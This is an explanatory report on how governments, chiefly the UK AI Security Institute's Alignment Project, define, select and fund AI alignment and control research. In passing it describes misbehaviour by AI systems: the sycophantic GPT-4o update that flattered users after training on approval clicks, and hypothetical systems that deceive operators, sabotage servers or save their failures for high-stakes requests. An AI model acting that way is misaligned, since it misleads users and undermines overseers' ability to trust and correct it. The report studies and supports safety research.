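# Alignment as a named category in government research funding

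## What does it mean for a government to fund alignment research?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Since 2025 some governments have funded such research under that name, while others have funded overlapping work under names such as safety, assurance, interpretability or control. The name matters because governments award money under written rules, and the wording can affect who applies, who is eligible and what officials later report having funded. The sums are also large for the field. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, a report by the AI policy news outlet Transformer, put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at around $12 million. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of this work and the main funder of Transformer.

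### Alignment and the terms around it

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the chatbot as also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had not intended this, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The cause was how developers train such models. They score a model's answers and train it to give answers that score well. OpenAI had added a new score built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened the main score, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The model got better at earning thumbs-up clicks, which were a stand-in for helpfulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),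 an expert review backed by some 30 governments, lists flattery and deception among the results of pushing training on human approval too far.

A system is aligned or misaligned relative to a particular party. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. By that definition, the updated GPT-4o was misaligned with OpenAI, even though some users enjoyed its praise. Other researchers define the term differently, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors published by Singapore AISI (the country's AI safety institute), notes that some of the definitions are incompatible. A common definition covers an AI system's goals, values and behaviour. In practice,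 most current work deals only with behaviour, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

The flattering chatbot was easy to spot and was quickly withdrawn. Public funders worry more about later systems. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, says that for these systems today's methods "may not hold up tomorrow".

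AI control is research on preventing harm from an AI system even if that system is misaligned. To address GPT-4o's flattery, an alignment researcher would look for a scoring method that does not teach it. A control researcher would assume that some bad behaviour will survive any training, and would build a monitor to catch it or a way to shut the system off. According to Uuk and colleagues, a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but developers might also keep control of a system that does not, given strong enough safeguards.

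Definitions of alignment and control differ on where one ends and the other begins. Singapore AISI's glossary divides them by timing, with alignment as the work of creating or modifying a system and control as monitoring and intervention afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the 2026 report's predecessor, defines control as the ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it, which would make OpenAI's withdrawal of the update an act of control. Under the Singapore glossary, a team that builds a detector for deceptive answers is doing alignment research when it uses the detector during training and control research when it uses it after release.

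AI safety is a wider field than alignment. The Singapore agenda includes risk assessment, safer development, control and what its contributors call societal resilience. Its priorities include screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA, which is a useful precaution but has nothing to do with whether a model pursues anyone's intentions. Misuse shows the difference more clearly, because a model that faithfully helps a thief is aligned to the thief but is still a safety problem for everyone else.

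"Trustworthy AI" is the loosest of these terms. Singapore AISI uses it for safety research as a whole, which aims at "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Officials elsewhere often extend it to privacy, fairness and transparency. A recruitment tool that ranks candidates exactly as the employer wishes is aligned to the employer, but it is untrustworthy if it leaks their addresses. Research under this heading may include alignment, but a government can fund a lot of it without funding any alignment research.

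### From a policy document to a database entry

Before a researcher receives public money, several groups have usually written or read a description of what the money is for. The word "alignment" can be added or dropped at any stage of this process, and its effect depends on where it appears.

The first step is usually a policy document, which sets out the government's priorities for agencies but usually carries no money of its own. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has a heading about investing in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model; robustness is reliable performance under unfamiliar or hostile conditions). The law firm McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the contents as "nonbinding policy goals". Under this heading, the plan names the Defense Advanced Research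 Projects Agency (DARPA) to lead a technology programme, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. DARPA still has to find a budget, choose a manager and decide what to buy. Congressional staff prepared the House Science Committee's *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) for a hearing in January 2026. Its questions included how the White House was coordinating implementation with the agencies and what challenges stood in the way.

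An agency then designs a programme. At ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research, much of this work falls to a programme director, who writes a thesis on what is worth attempting, takes comments from researchers and oversees the spending. ARIA credits the design of its Safeguarded AI programme to the programme's first director, David Dalrymple. Whoever designs the programme can replace the policy document's terms with different ones, so a ministry may ask for "trustworthy AI" and get a programme on mathematical proof, or the reverse.

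Applicants mostly learn about the programme through a funding call, a published invitation to apply with rules on who and what is eligible. The call's title affects whom it attracts. When UK AISI opened its Alignment Project in 2025, one of the partners, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, advertised it to its readers. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) used "alignment" in the headline and "AI safety research projects" in the opening sentence. This probably widened the audience, since a psychologist or an information theorist could have relevant skills without ever having used the word "alignment". The UK government's listing, *The Alignment Project*, addressed this difficulty by welcoming people "just beginning to explore" the subject.

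A call's scope statement sets out which research the funder will pay for, so its wording matters more than the title's. UK AISI's *How to apply* defined eligible work as research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", which was wider than the title. The institute encouraged applicants in doubt to apply and said staff would decide whether a proposal was in scope. The exact limits of the category were therefore left to officials' judgement and cannot be determined from the published wording alone.

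Reviewers then compare the remaining proposals on several criteria, including relevance, which tests whether a proposal falls within the scope. UK AISI gave its reviewers five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team could deliver with the resources it requested. To be relevant, proposals had to fit the project's objectives, and the institute especially welcomed those in its priority research areas. But an applicant whose proposal was central to the topic could still lose to a stronger team whose proposal was less central. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and each organisation in the funding coalition was free to score them by its own criteria, so "relevant" may not have had a single meaning even within one competition.

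After grants are awarded, government databases sort them into categories, and outside analysts search their titles and abstracts for keywords, so that ministers and journalists can learn how much a country spends on a subject. This classification cannot change the project, but it can affect the next policy document. If the count for alignment is near zero, an official may reasonably conclude that nobody is working on it.

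Keyword searches can confuse the technical sense of "alignment" with the ordinary one, which administrators often use. UK AISI's relevance criterion is that research "align with the objectives of the Alignment Project", and the diplomacy section of the White House plan has a heading on aligning protection measures globally. A person can easily recognize these as ordinary uses, but reading grants by hand doesn't fully solve the problem, because the technical sense is unsettled too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts from the observation that subfields using the term differ in motivation and scope, so whoever codes the grants must still choose which subfields' use of it to count.

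### Four ways a label can fail

False inclusion means funding or counting a project as alignment research when it does not address the problem the funder meant by the term. For example, an alignment fund might pay for software that cuts the electricity bill of AI training, on the argument that alignment researchers train models too. Even excellent software of this kind would not make the models more likely to do what anyone intends. A control project in a fund open to "alignment and control" is not a false inclusion, even if a reader considers the two fields separate, because the standard is what the funder meant.

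False exclusion is the opposite mistake, in which a count leaves out a project that addresses the problem but lacks the label. For example, a mathematician might use a grant to work out how to prove that a learning system will stay within its operator's instructions, and publish the result as "formal verification". An analyst who counts alignment grants by keyword would miss hers.

Relabelling means describing existing research in a funder's favoured terms without changing the work. For example, a hypothetical laboratory has spent ten years making image recognition less sensitive to blur. When a government calls for alignment research proposals, the laboratory applies to study "aligned vision" with the same experiments, staff and equipment.

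The fourth failure is a lack of additionality, the extent to which a grant causes research that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose a university team already has three years of charity money to study deception in chatbots. If a government pays for the same study and the charity's money goes to refurbishing the building, the public grant has funded no extra alignment research, even though the project is on topic and honestly described. ARIA includes a version of this test in its programme documents. Two of them, both titled *Safeguarded AI*, one by Dalrymple (2024) and one by his successor Ammann, open with the condition that a programme should seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That is a forecast about a whole programme by the people who want to run it, so it is little evidence that any single grant is additional. Additionality is also hard to establish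 afterwards, because no one can observe what would have happened without the grant.

These failures overlap, and relabelling is not always a fault. If the mathematician adds "alignment" to her next abstract, she corrects a false exclusion without changing any theorem. Relabelling does damage when the work is off topic, or when it would have gone ahead anyway and takes the place of new work.

The effect of a mistake also depends on who makes it. A review panel that wrongly includes a project misdirects money, while the same mistake in a database only makes a total wrong, at least until someone relies on that total. The hardest errors to detect are probably those caused by the title of a funding call, because a researcher who sees "alignment" there, decides the call is for other people and never applies leaves no record to audit.

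### Three cases in order

Safeguarded AI came first, with ARIA publishing its founding thesis in February 2024. One of its funding calls ran from 11 April to 28 May 2024, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's listing for researchers, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and the British government announced the Alignment Project on 30 July in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

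When Britain launched the Alignment Project in 2025, Transformer treated it as a companion to the American Action Plan, since the White House had just "called for similar funding". That comparison is defensible on substance, but of Safeguarded AI, the Action Plan and the Alignment Project, only the last has "alignment" in its name. The Action Plan is also a statement of priorities, while the other two are programmes with calls, reviewers and grants.

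## What did the UK's Alignment Project accept as alignment research?

UK AISI accepted research on both alignment and control, and it allowed other AI safety work that applicants could connect to either. To find out what qualified, a researcher considering applying in August 2025 had to read a definition on the project's website, two research questions, a list of eleven research areas, the assessment criteria and a long document of answers to applicants' queries. The wording varies between these sources, which matters most for work at the edges of the field, such as privacy research.

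These rules have applied to only one round, which opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. The UK government has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

### The definition and the two questions

On the project's website, UK AISI defines alignment as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It adds that such systems should perform reliably when the stakes are high and stay "under human oversight and control". The part about goals is close to the usual meaning of alignment, but the rest is wider. A model that faithfully helps a thief would not count as aligned under this definition, because its behaviour is harmful. The definition also includes human control, which many researchers treat as a separate subject.

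UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets a more specific test for funding. A project is in scope if it addresses either how to stop AI systems from doing things that endanger "our collective security", including things they may actively try to do, or how to design systems that would not try to do such things at all. Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its servers. A team working on prevention might study which commands should require a person's approval, while a team working on design would try to train an agent that never tries to sabotage the servers.

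The website does not name these questions, but in a version for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, the Alignment Project labelled the question about prevention "AI Control" and the question about design "AI Alignment". By those labels, only half of the project's scope was alignment, whereas the website's definition covered all of it. The difference did not matter to applicants, since addressing either question was enough, but an analyst adding up Britain's spending on alignment would get a different total depending on which version she used.

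The two questions are narrower than the definition in one respect, because they concern only risks to collective security. The flattering version of GPT-4o was misaligned by the website's definition, but it was hardly a threat to collective security. Officials do not seem to have read the phrase so strictly. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the document of answers to applicants, one query is whether a project may tackle several "alignment problems, like sycophancy and deception". The institute said yes, provided the project stayed focused. (Sycophancy is the technical term for a chatbot's flattery.)

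### The eleven research areas

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists these areas, in an order that runs roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory, the study of how training shapes a system's behaviour on new inputs
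- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation, meaning the later stages of training and ways to draw out what a model can do or knows
- AI control

Many of these headings are academic disciplines rather than problems. UK AISI wrote the agenda as sets of questions for particular disciplines and advised readers to skip to their own. As a result, the same problem appears under several headings. The most frequent is scalable oversight, the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for behaviour that people cannot efficiently judge. The agenda has separate versions of it for complexity theorists, economists and psychologists.

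The version for complexity theorists is mostly about debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue over an answer and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In earlier OpenAI experiments with human debaters, described in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Researchers have since designed a variant called prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Its designers proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time.

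UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the proof of the estimator's existence relies on an exponential-time algorithm, whose running time multiplies with each increase in the size of the problem. If the time doubles with every extra step, a problem of 100 steps takes about 10^30 operations, which is far too many in practice. The institute suspects that exponential running time is unavoidable. It asks applicants to prove this or find a counterexample, and also to look for natural assumptions under which a much faster algorithm would work. A successful project could consist of a single theorem and make no mention of chatbots.

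The alignment team at UK AISI argues for funding theorems because a sufficiently advanced AI system could choose when to fail. In the team's example, a training method guarantees good behaviour in 99.9% of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining 0.1% as random failures, scattered across the requests the system receives. But an advanced system could save its failures for the few requests where they do the most damage, so good results on ordinary requests would be weak evidence of safety. The team wants mathematical guarantees for this worst case, and experiments to check that the theory applies to real systems.

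One question in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* builds on a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that an employer who does not know everything a worker could do is best off with a linear contract, in which pay rises in proportion to output. If a restaurant owner gives her manager a tenth of the takings, for example, whatever raises his pay also raises her income, so she doesn't need to know every action open to him. The result assumes that the worker cannot do anything ruinous, such as sabotage, but the institute is worried about exactly such actions by AI systems. It therefore asks what arrangement is best when the employer has to trade a lower probability of harm against a less useful system.

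The questions for cognitive scientists concern the systematic errors people make in the judgements used to train models. For example, judges may be unable to tell from reading a model's code whether it will run. If three of them hesitantly approve a program and a fourth is certain that it is broken, a simple majority vote would teach the model that the program was good. UK AISI asks whether training would improve if each judgement were weighted by the judge's confidence, or if less weight went to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. It also asks whether judges do better when they discuss an answer first or have longer to think.

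Some of the proposed experiments would not need an AI system. Nobody had tested prover-estimator debate when the institute wrote the agenda, and the institute suggests using human participants where current models aren't capable enough to carry out a debate. A psychologist could therefore win an alignment grant for studying debates between people, and the funder would probably not be clear from the title of the resulting paper.

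The questions in learning theory come closest to ordinary machine learning. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes the question of why certain batch sizes (the number of examples a model processes between adjustments) work better than others. The institute reasons that anyone who could predict when a training run was heading towards harmful behaviour could intervene before the harm occurred. But an engineer who only wanted faster training might run the same experiments. A reviewer could not tell her project from an alignment project by the agenda's wording alone, and would need to look at what she planned to do with the results.

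Other parts of the agenda are easier to connect to misbehaviour. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* covers how researchers might detect risks too rare to observe directly. On interpretability, UK AISI warns that current techniques for studying a model's internals may not work on future models.

Control is the last heading on the list, but it also appears under other headings. One question for economists is how operators can safely use a model they know is misaligned. The section for cognitive scientists includes work on how well people can review the output of an AI system they do not trust. The agenda's control research generally involves limiting what a system can do, having people or other models check its work, and testing these precautions before anyone relies on them. The institute's case for funding this research is that current alignment methods cannot ensure that more capable systems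 will act safely, whereas developers can evaluate and use control measures now, without a fundamental breakthrough.

### Why the list favours neglected areas

The Alignment Project said its staff had deliberately focused on areas they thought "the AI safety community currently underrates", and its list of eleven areas was not meant to cover the whole field. The staff hoped the list would be a novel contribution, but their introduction does not explain how they judged which areas were underrated.

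UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* suggests part of the motive. The institute wanted more ideas, and more varied ones, and it expected to need people from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". An economic argument, which the institute does not make in these documents, also supports this approach. AI companies already fund some approaches to alignment, so an extra million pounds probably achieves more in a field that few people fund. A grant there is also more likely to support work that nobody else would have paid for. However, a field can be unpopular because it is unpromising, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether researchers have neglected a field or are right to avoid it.

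Some areas on the list are much more detailed than others. The Alignment Project says this is largely because its alignment and control teams, or their collaborators, had worked on the more detailed ones, which is why so many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate. The staff asked readers not to treat the amount of detail as a ranking and hoped to fill in the thinner areas later.

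Popular subjects were still eligible. The same introduction directs applicants to other lists of problems, including those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research (known for its work on control). It also welcomes projects on problems not listed in any of the eleven areas, as long as they address one of the two research questions.

### Who could apply, and what counted as relevant

The rules about applicants were in some ways stricter than the rules about subjects. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply, subject to legal and financial checks. According to UK AISI, the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. Independent researchers could apply, and the institute might match them with an organisation to manage the grant. Companies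 might receive venture capital in return for shares instead of a grant, and those that had already received more than £315,000 in certain UK subsidies over three years could be ineligible.

Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. They could pay for salaries, equipment and travel, but not for lobbying.

When someone asked whether career changers with little research experience could apply, UK AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field, so the open invitation to newcomers was probably most useful to experienced researchers from other disciplines.

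Proposals had to pass all five assessment criteria, so a strong team could not make up for an irrelevant topic. A relevant project had to fit UK AISI's broad objectives, which it described as ensuring that developers build advanced AI "safely, reliably, and for society's benefit". Applicants also had to define their problem well and were expected to explain how the research would advance the priorities, fill gaps in existing knowledge, or give policymakers and practitioners something to act on. Since these were alternatives, a project could apparently satisfy that part of the test by filling a gap that the agenda did not mention.

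Projects did not strictly have to fit the research priorities to meet the relevance criterion, but the priorities also appear elsewhere in the guidance. Under the practical use criterion, outputs should be "in line with the Research Priorities", and the application form required every applicant to choose a priority area. A researcher with an unlisted topic had to pick the nearest heading and justify the topic in a problem statement of no more than 500 words. The innovation criterion was whether a project would advance research on "safe AI development and/or deployment", which is a much wider subject than misaligned systems. An earlier version of the guidance from UK AISI has the same scope and criteria, so the institute did not widen them when it revised the guidance.

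It was therefore unclear whether the research priorities were a preference or a requirement, and at least one applicant noticed.

### What the clarification document added

UK AISI held a webinar for applicants on 11 August 2025. Someone pointed out that the two research questions were quite broad compared with the listed areas, and asked whether grants would go only to those areas. In an answer published two days later, UK AISI said the fund was looking for a fit with its stated priorities but was "open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety".

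This is some of the broadest wording in the project's documents. The agenda had already invited unlisted topics, but only if they addressed one of the two questions. Read literally, the new answer would also allow the many AI safety topics that neither question covers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Officials probably did not intend this, since they left the relevance criterion unchanged and innovative topics still had to meet it.

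Other answers from the webinar widened the scope in smaller ways. The guidance describes the fund as paying for "mitigations", so one applicant asked whether a project could investigate new threats instead of defences. Such projects were eligible if they were relevant to AI safety and applicants could show that they might be useful. Another applicant asked whether the institute had a specific definition of AI. The reply began with "Yes" but gave no definition. According to the reply, research on vision models and other non-text systems was eligible.

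Applicants could probably read the answers on security, privacy and non-technical research from the launch on 30 July. According to the document's version history, the only addition on 13 August was the final section, with the questions from the webinar, and these answers come earlier in the document. In that case, most of the breadth in the institute's scope was there from the beginning.

Under those answers, research on software and hardware security was in scope "if linked to AI safety and security risks", as was research on data privacy. This condition excludes very little security research, because anyone who studies the security of AI software can link it to a security risk. Non-technical applications, including work on governance and international relations, were welcome if they fitted the project's priorities and passed the criteria. That condition may have been harder to meet, because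 none of the eleven areas is about governance. A political scientist would have had to show how her study served an agenda written mainly for other disciplines.

### One privacy proposal, tested against each part of the scope

Suppose a university group wants to train a medical chatbot on hospital records so that nobody can later extract a patient's details from it. The group plans to use differential privacy, a well-known technique that adds calibrated random noise during training.

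The proposal fits the website's definition of alignment because a chatbot that recited a stranger's diagnosis would be doing something harmful that the hospital did not intend.

The proposal has more trouble with the two research questions, which concern actions that an AI system may attempt and that threaten collective security. Here the danger comes from an outsider who tricks the chatbot into revealing what it has memorised, and the chatbot isn't attempting anything. The group could argue that a leak from a national health service would threaten collective security. That would address the scale of the harm, but the risk still would not come from a misaligned system, so on a strict reading the proposal fails here.

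The group could cite two passages in the research areas, but neither closely matches its plan. In its questions for complexity theorists, UK AISI mentions differential privacy only as a field where a certain mathematical model has been successful. The learning theory questions come closer, since they ask when a model that appears aligned in training stops behaving that way in new situations, and give "leaking private information" as an example. The group's plan does not address that question because it is about what the chatbot memorises, not how its behaviour changes.

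Under the clarification document, the proposal passes easily. A leak of medical records is a security risk, and the chatbot is an AI system.

A reviewer who judged the relevance criterion by the two questions would probably reject the proposal, but one who started from the clarification document could reasonably accept it. The proposal might still fail on innovation, since the technique is already well known.

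Suppose the group instead trains the chatbot to withhold patients' details and then tests whether it still does so in situations that never came up in training, such as requests from another AI agent instead of a doctor. If it doesn't, the group looks for a training method that makes it withhold the details in those situations too. This version closely matches the question in learning theory, and it is about designing systems that do not misbehave in the first place. The group would still have to explain how a hospital chatbot relates to collective security, perhaps by presenting medical records as a test case for secrets of any kind.

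The experiment has changed, so this is not relabelling. Relabelling would have meant keeping the group's original plan and adding a paragraph about misaligned AI to the problem statement. Given the clarification document's wording on privacy, that version would have had a fair chance of being judged relevant.

### How distinct was the category from AISI's other grants?

The Alignment Project was not the institute's only grant scheme. UK AISI's *Grants* describes two others.

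The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first. The British government announced them at the 2024 Seoul AI Summit, and they aim to make society more resilient to risks from AI in settings such as financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The institute selected 20 projects that study how AI systems interact with the institutions around them. These interactions can go wrong even if every system does what its owner wants. For example, several banks' trading systems might all follow instructions faithfully and all sell at the same moment.

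The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, almost five months before the Alignment Project. It offered universities and non-profit organisations £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research in fields such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. Proposals had to fit the remit of UK AISI, which is broad because the institute describes its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The fund was also open to "other innovative topics" relevant to developing AI safely and securely, and the institute later used almost the same words for the Alignment Project.

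The Challenge Fund required applicants to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's criteria had no such condition. The nearest equivalent was a budget statement of up to 200 words in which applicants explained why they needed the money. UK AISI also let them combine its grant with other funding, as long as they declared it.

On paper, the three schemes had different subjects: failures across society, security and misuse, and misaligned systems. The boundaries look much softer in the clarification document. Asked whether unsuccessful applicants to the Challenge Fund or the first phase of the systemic safety programme could reuse their applications for the Alignment Project, UK AISI answered "Yes" and encouraged them to look for opportunities there. It was stricter about repeat applications within the Alignment Project, saying it would reject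 exact copies of earlier proposals in later rounds.

The answer did not guarantee a grant, since a recycled proposal still had to pass all five criteria. A plan to protect a power grid from ordinary software faults, for example, would presumably have failed on relevance. But officials evidently expected that some research they had considered as security or systemic safety could also qualify as alignment research. A study of AI agents that deceive their operators could plausibly fit more than one scheme. An analyst who sorted grants by scheme name would have recorded that study as security research if the Challenge Fund had paid for it, but as alignment research if the Challenge Fund had turned it down and the Alignment Project had accepted it a few months later.

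## Which projects did the Alignment Project fund, and who decided?

The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in its first round, on subjects ranging from the economics of incentives to the mathematics of training. UK AISI ran the selection, and a coalition of governments, companies and charities provided the money. About seven in eight proposals failed at the first stage, when reviewers had only short outlines to judge.

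### From 800 proposals to 60

UK AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At most 12.6% of applications reached the shortlist, and 59.4% of those won funding. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%.

The winning projects came from eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that contains UK AISI. So at least 34 countries had applicants but no winners. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because many of those countries may have sent only a few proposals. At a success rate of 7.5%, a country with five proposals would have about a two-in-three chance of winning nothing.

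First-stage applications closed on 10 September 2025, and UK AISI planned to tell applicants the outcome a week later. If the institute kept to that timetable and reviewers started only after the deadline, they had to review more than 110 outlines a day, each with main statements of up to 1,200 words in total. They may have started earlier, since the call opened on 30 July.

UK AISI assessed every outline on all five criteria, but its announcement has no figures for how many failed on each, so readers cannot tell from the success rates how strictly the institute applied its definition of alignment research. It had also warned that unsuccessful applicants would receive no individual feedback. A rejected privacy researcher, for example, could not tell whether reviewers thought her proposal was off topic or on topic but weak.

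### Sponsors, panel and board

Experts called research sponsors did the first quality review. UK AISI sometimes called them "AISI Research Sponsors" in its answers to applicants, so most were probably its own staff.

Once a proposal was shortlisted, its sponsor switched from judging it to helping the applicant improve it. Over three or four weeks, the sponsor advised on the research question, methods, risks and budget, and checked the full application before submission. UK AISI kept sponsors off the panel that assessed full applications to avoid what it called "advocacy bias", since sponsors would probably want the proposals they had worked on to succeed. Under the published procedure, the panel made recommendations and a selection board made the decisions. The February announcement instead mentions expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which are presumably the same bodies.

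The separation protected only the second stage. The panel saw only proposals that had passed the sponsors' review, and sponsors had already helped to improve them. If a sponsor who worked on debate had rejected an unfamiliar idea from economics because she did not see its value, the panel would never have seen it. There is no evidence that sponsors favoured familiar work, and their advice may well have helped newcomers who had good ideas but knew little about alignment. Still, the first review removed around 700 proposals and the panel and board removed 41, so the sponsors probably had more influence on the portfolio than the people who formally approved it.

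The project also has seven expert advisers, whose job is to "guide the direction and research focus", according to UK AISI. They have no part in choosing individual projects under the published selection procedure. One of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won an award. UK AISI had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, but it did not explain in its announcement how it had handled this one.

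Companies had to seek venture capital instead of the grants open to universities and non-profits, which can fund work with no commercial use, such as proving a theorem. Investors normally want a company to make money, so one with a good idea for alignment research but no plausible product may have had little chance. UK AISI also warned that projects with venture capital might face extra restrictions on publishing commercial or sensitive information.

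It is unclear how much this second route mattered. UK AISI described all 60 winners as grantees, and the projects it highlighted belong to universities and a non-profit.

### Five of the funded projects

UK AISI's announcement links to a full list of awardees and describes three projects that the institute chose to show the portfolio's range. Stanford University has described two more. These five projects, three of them led from Stanford, are too few to show how the coalition divided its money between fields. Sorting all 60 projects by research area would require the full list.

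LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. One part of the project aims to have the model keep track of where statements in its web training data came from and how far to trust them. For example, instead of learning that a drug is harmless, the model might learn that the manufacturer's website calls it harmless. UK AISI expects this to help the model separate fact from opinion and make it less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing.

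The other part divides reasoning between two components, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the argument. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should not pursue goals of its own. A checker with no goals would have no reason to deceive anyone. In support of the project, UK AISI argues that such systems could be easier to supervise and less prone to manipulation, and that the work could help align AI systems much more capable than people.

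**Mechanism and information design.** The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the rules and incentives around AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good overall result, as in a well-run auction. Information design is about what each participant should know. The project's first topic is how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs result. The flattering version of GPT-4o is an extreme example of this adaptation.

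Their second topic is memory. Developers can choose whether an AI system remembers or forgets, which may let them influence it in ways that would not work on people. For example, an inspector could test the same agent a hundred times and wipe its memory after each test, so that it never learned from experience what a test looks like. UK AISI hopes the project will give developers and policymakers principled ways to balance capability against safety. The project fits UK AISI's stated reason for including economics in its agenda, that methods designed with strategic AI agents in mind may keep working as the agents become more capable.

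**Energy Conserving Descent.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can give similar results on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one a current optimiser will reach. This is a problem for alignment if only some of those settings produce good behaviour in new situations.

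Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which they designed to follow a known probability distribution. Researchers could then calculate in advance how likely training is to end in one kind of solution rather than another. The Stanford team will test the method at a larger scale and check whether a change to the model's attention blocks (the parts that relate the words in a text to one another) makes training faster and better. It will also examine whether this predictability lets developers steer training towards complex solutions that are aligned and away from simpler ones that are misaligned. UK AISI's argument for the project depends mostly on this last test. The method could improve speed and performance without making any model safer.

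Stanford's department of management science and engineering (MS&E) lists the other two awards in a notice, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Ben Van Roy's *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment* is an attempt to describe in general terms how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads *(Mis)aligned Preferences*, a project on what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up clicks is one example of why the choice of data matters.

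Classifying the projects by the question each tries to answer puts the economists' project under economic theory on UK AISI's list of research areas, and the work on optimisers under learning theory. The other three are harder to place. Scientist AI, for instance, combines interpretability with a form of scalable oversight. A count based on the areas applicants chose could therefore differ from one based on an analyst's reading of the projects.

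### From £15 million to £27 million

The Alignment Project started with £15 million. At the launch, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder in the coalition, described this as a plan to direct "up to $20 million", about the same amount. In February 2026 the coalition added £12 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the new total. The remaining £6.4 million came from Microsoft and other new partners, but neither UK AISI nor DSIT broke down that amount in their announcements.

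Public descriptions of the total differ in both amount and wording:

| Date | Who described it | Amount | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | UK AISI | £15 million | Available for distribution |
| February 2026 | DSIT | Over £27 million | "Now available", backing some 60 projects |
| June 2026 | Resolution | £30 million | Size of the project, according to former staff |
| August 2026 | UK government | Over £27 million | "Awarded" to over 60 projects |

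The £30 million figure is probably rounded, but it could matter whether the money was "available" or "awarded". Only awarded money is committed to particular projects, and the rest may remain unspent. Recipients may not have received even the awarded money yet, because UK AISI normally pays its grants monthly in arrears.

We can't tell which word is right from the average grant size. If the coalition had awarded only the original £15 million, the average would be £250,000 per project. If it had awarded all £27 million, the average would be £450,000. Both are well within the project's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. The coalition may have committed more of the money between February and August, which would also explain why "60 projects" became "over 60". Or whoever updated the website may have used "awarded" loosely. Adding up the individual grants would show how much was awarded.

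The £27 million total includes money from OpenAI and from other companies, charities and governments, so it is not the amount the British government spent on alignment research. Neither announcement gives Britain's share.

### Did OpenAI influence the selection?

OpenAI has an obvious stake in the results of alignment research, since some of it may show that the company's own methods do not work. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company funds such work anyway because AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds. OpenAI also wanted outside researchers to explore ideas that would still be useful if today's main methods stopped working on more advanced systems.

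The company said its grant would let the project fund more proposals that reviewers had already vetted. It said the grant did not create a new selection process or "influence the existing process". But UK AISI's guidance allowed funders to score applications by their own criteria, and UK AISI told applicants that other funders might set different grant terms.

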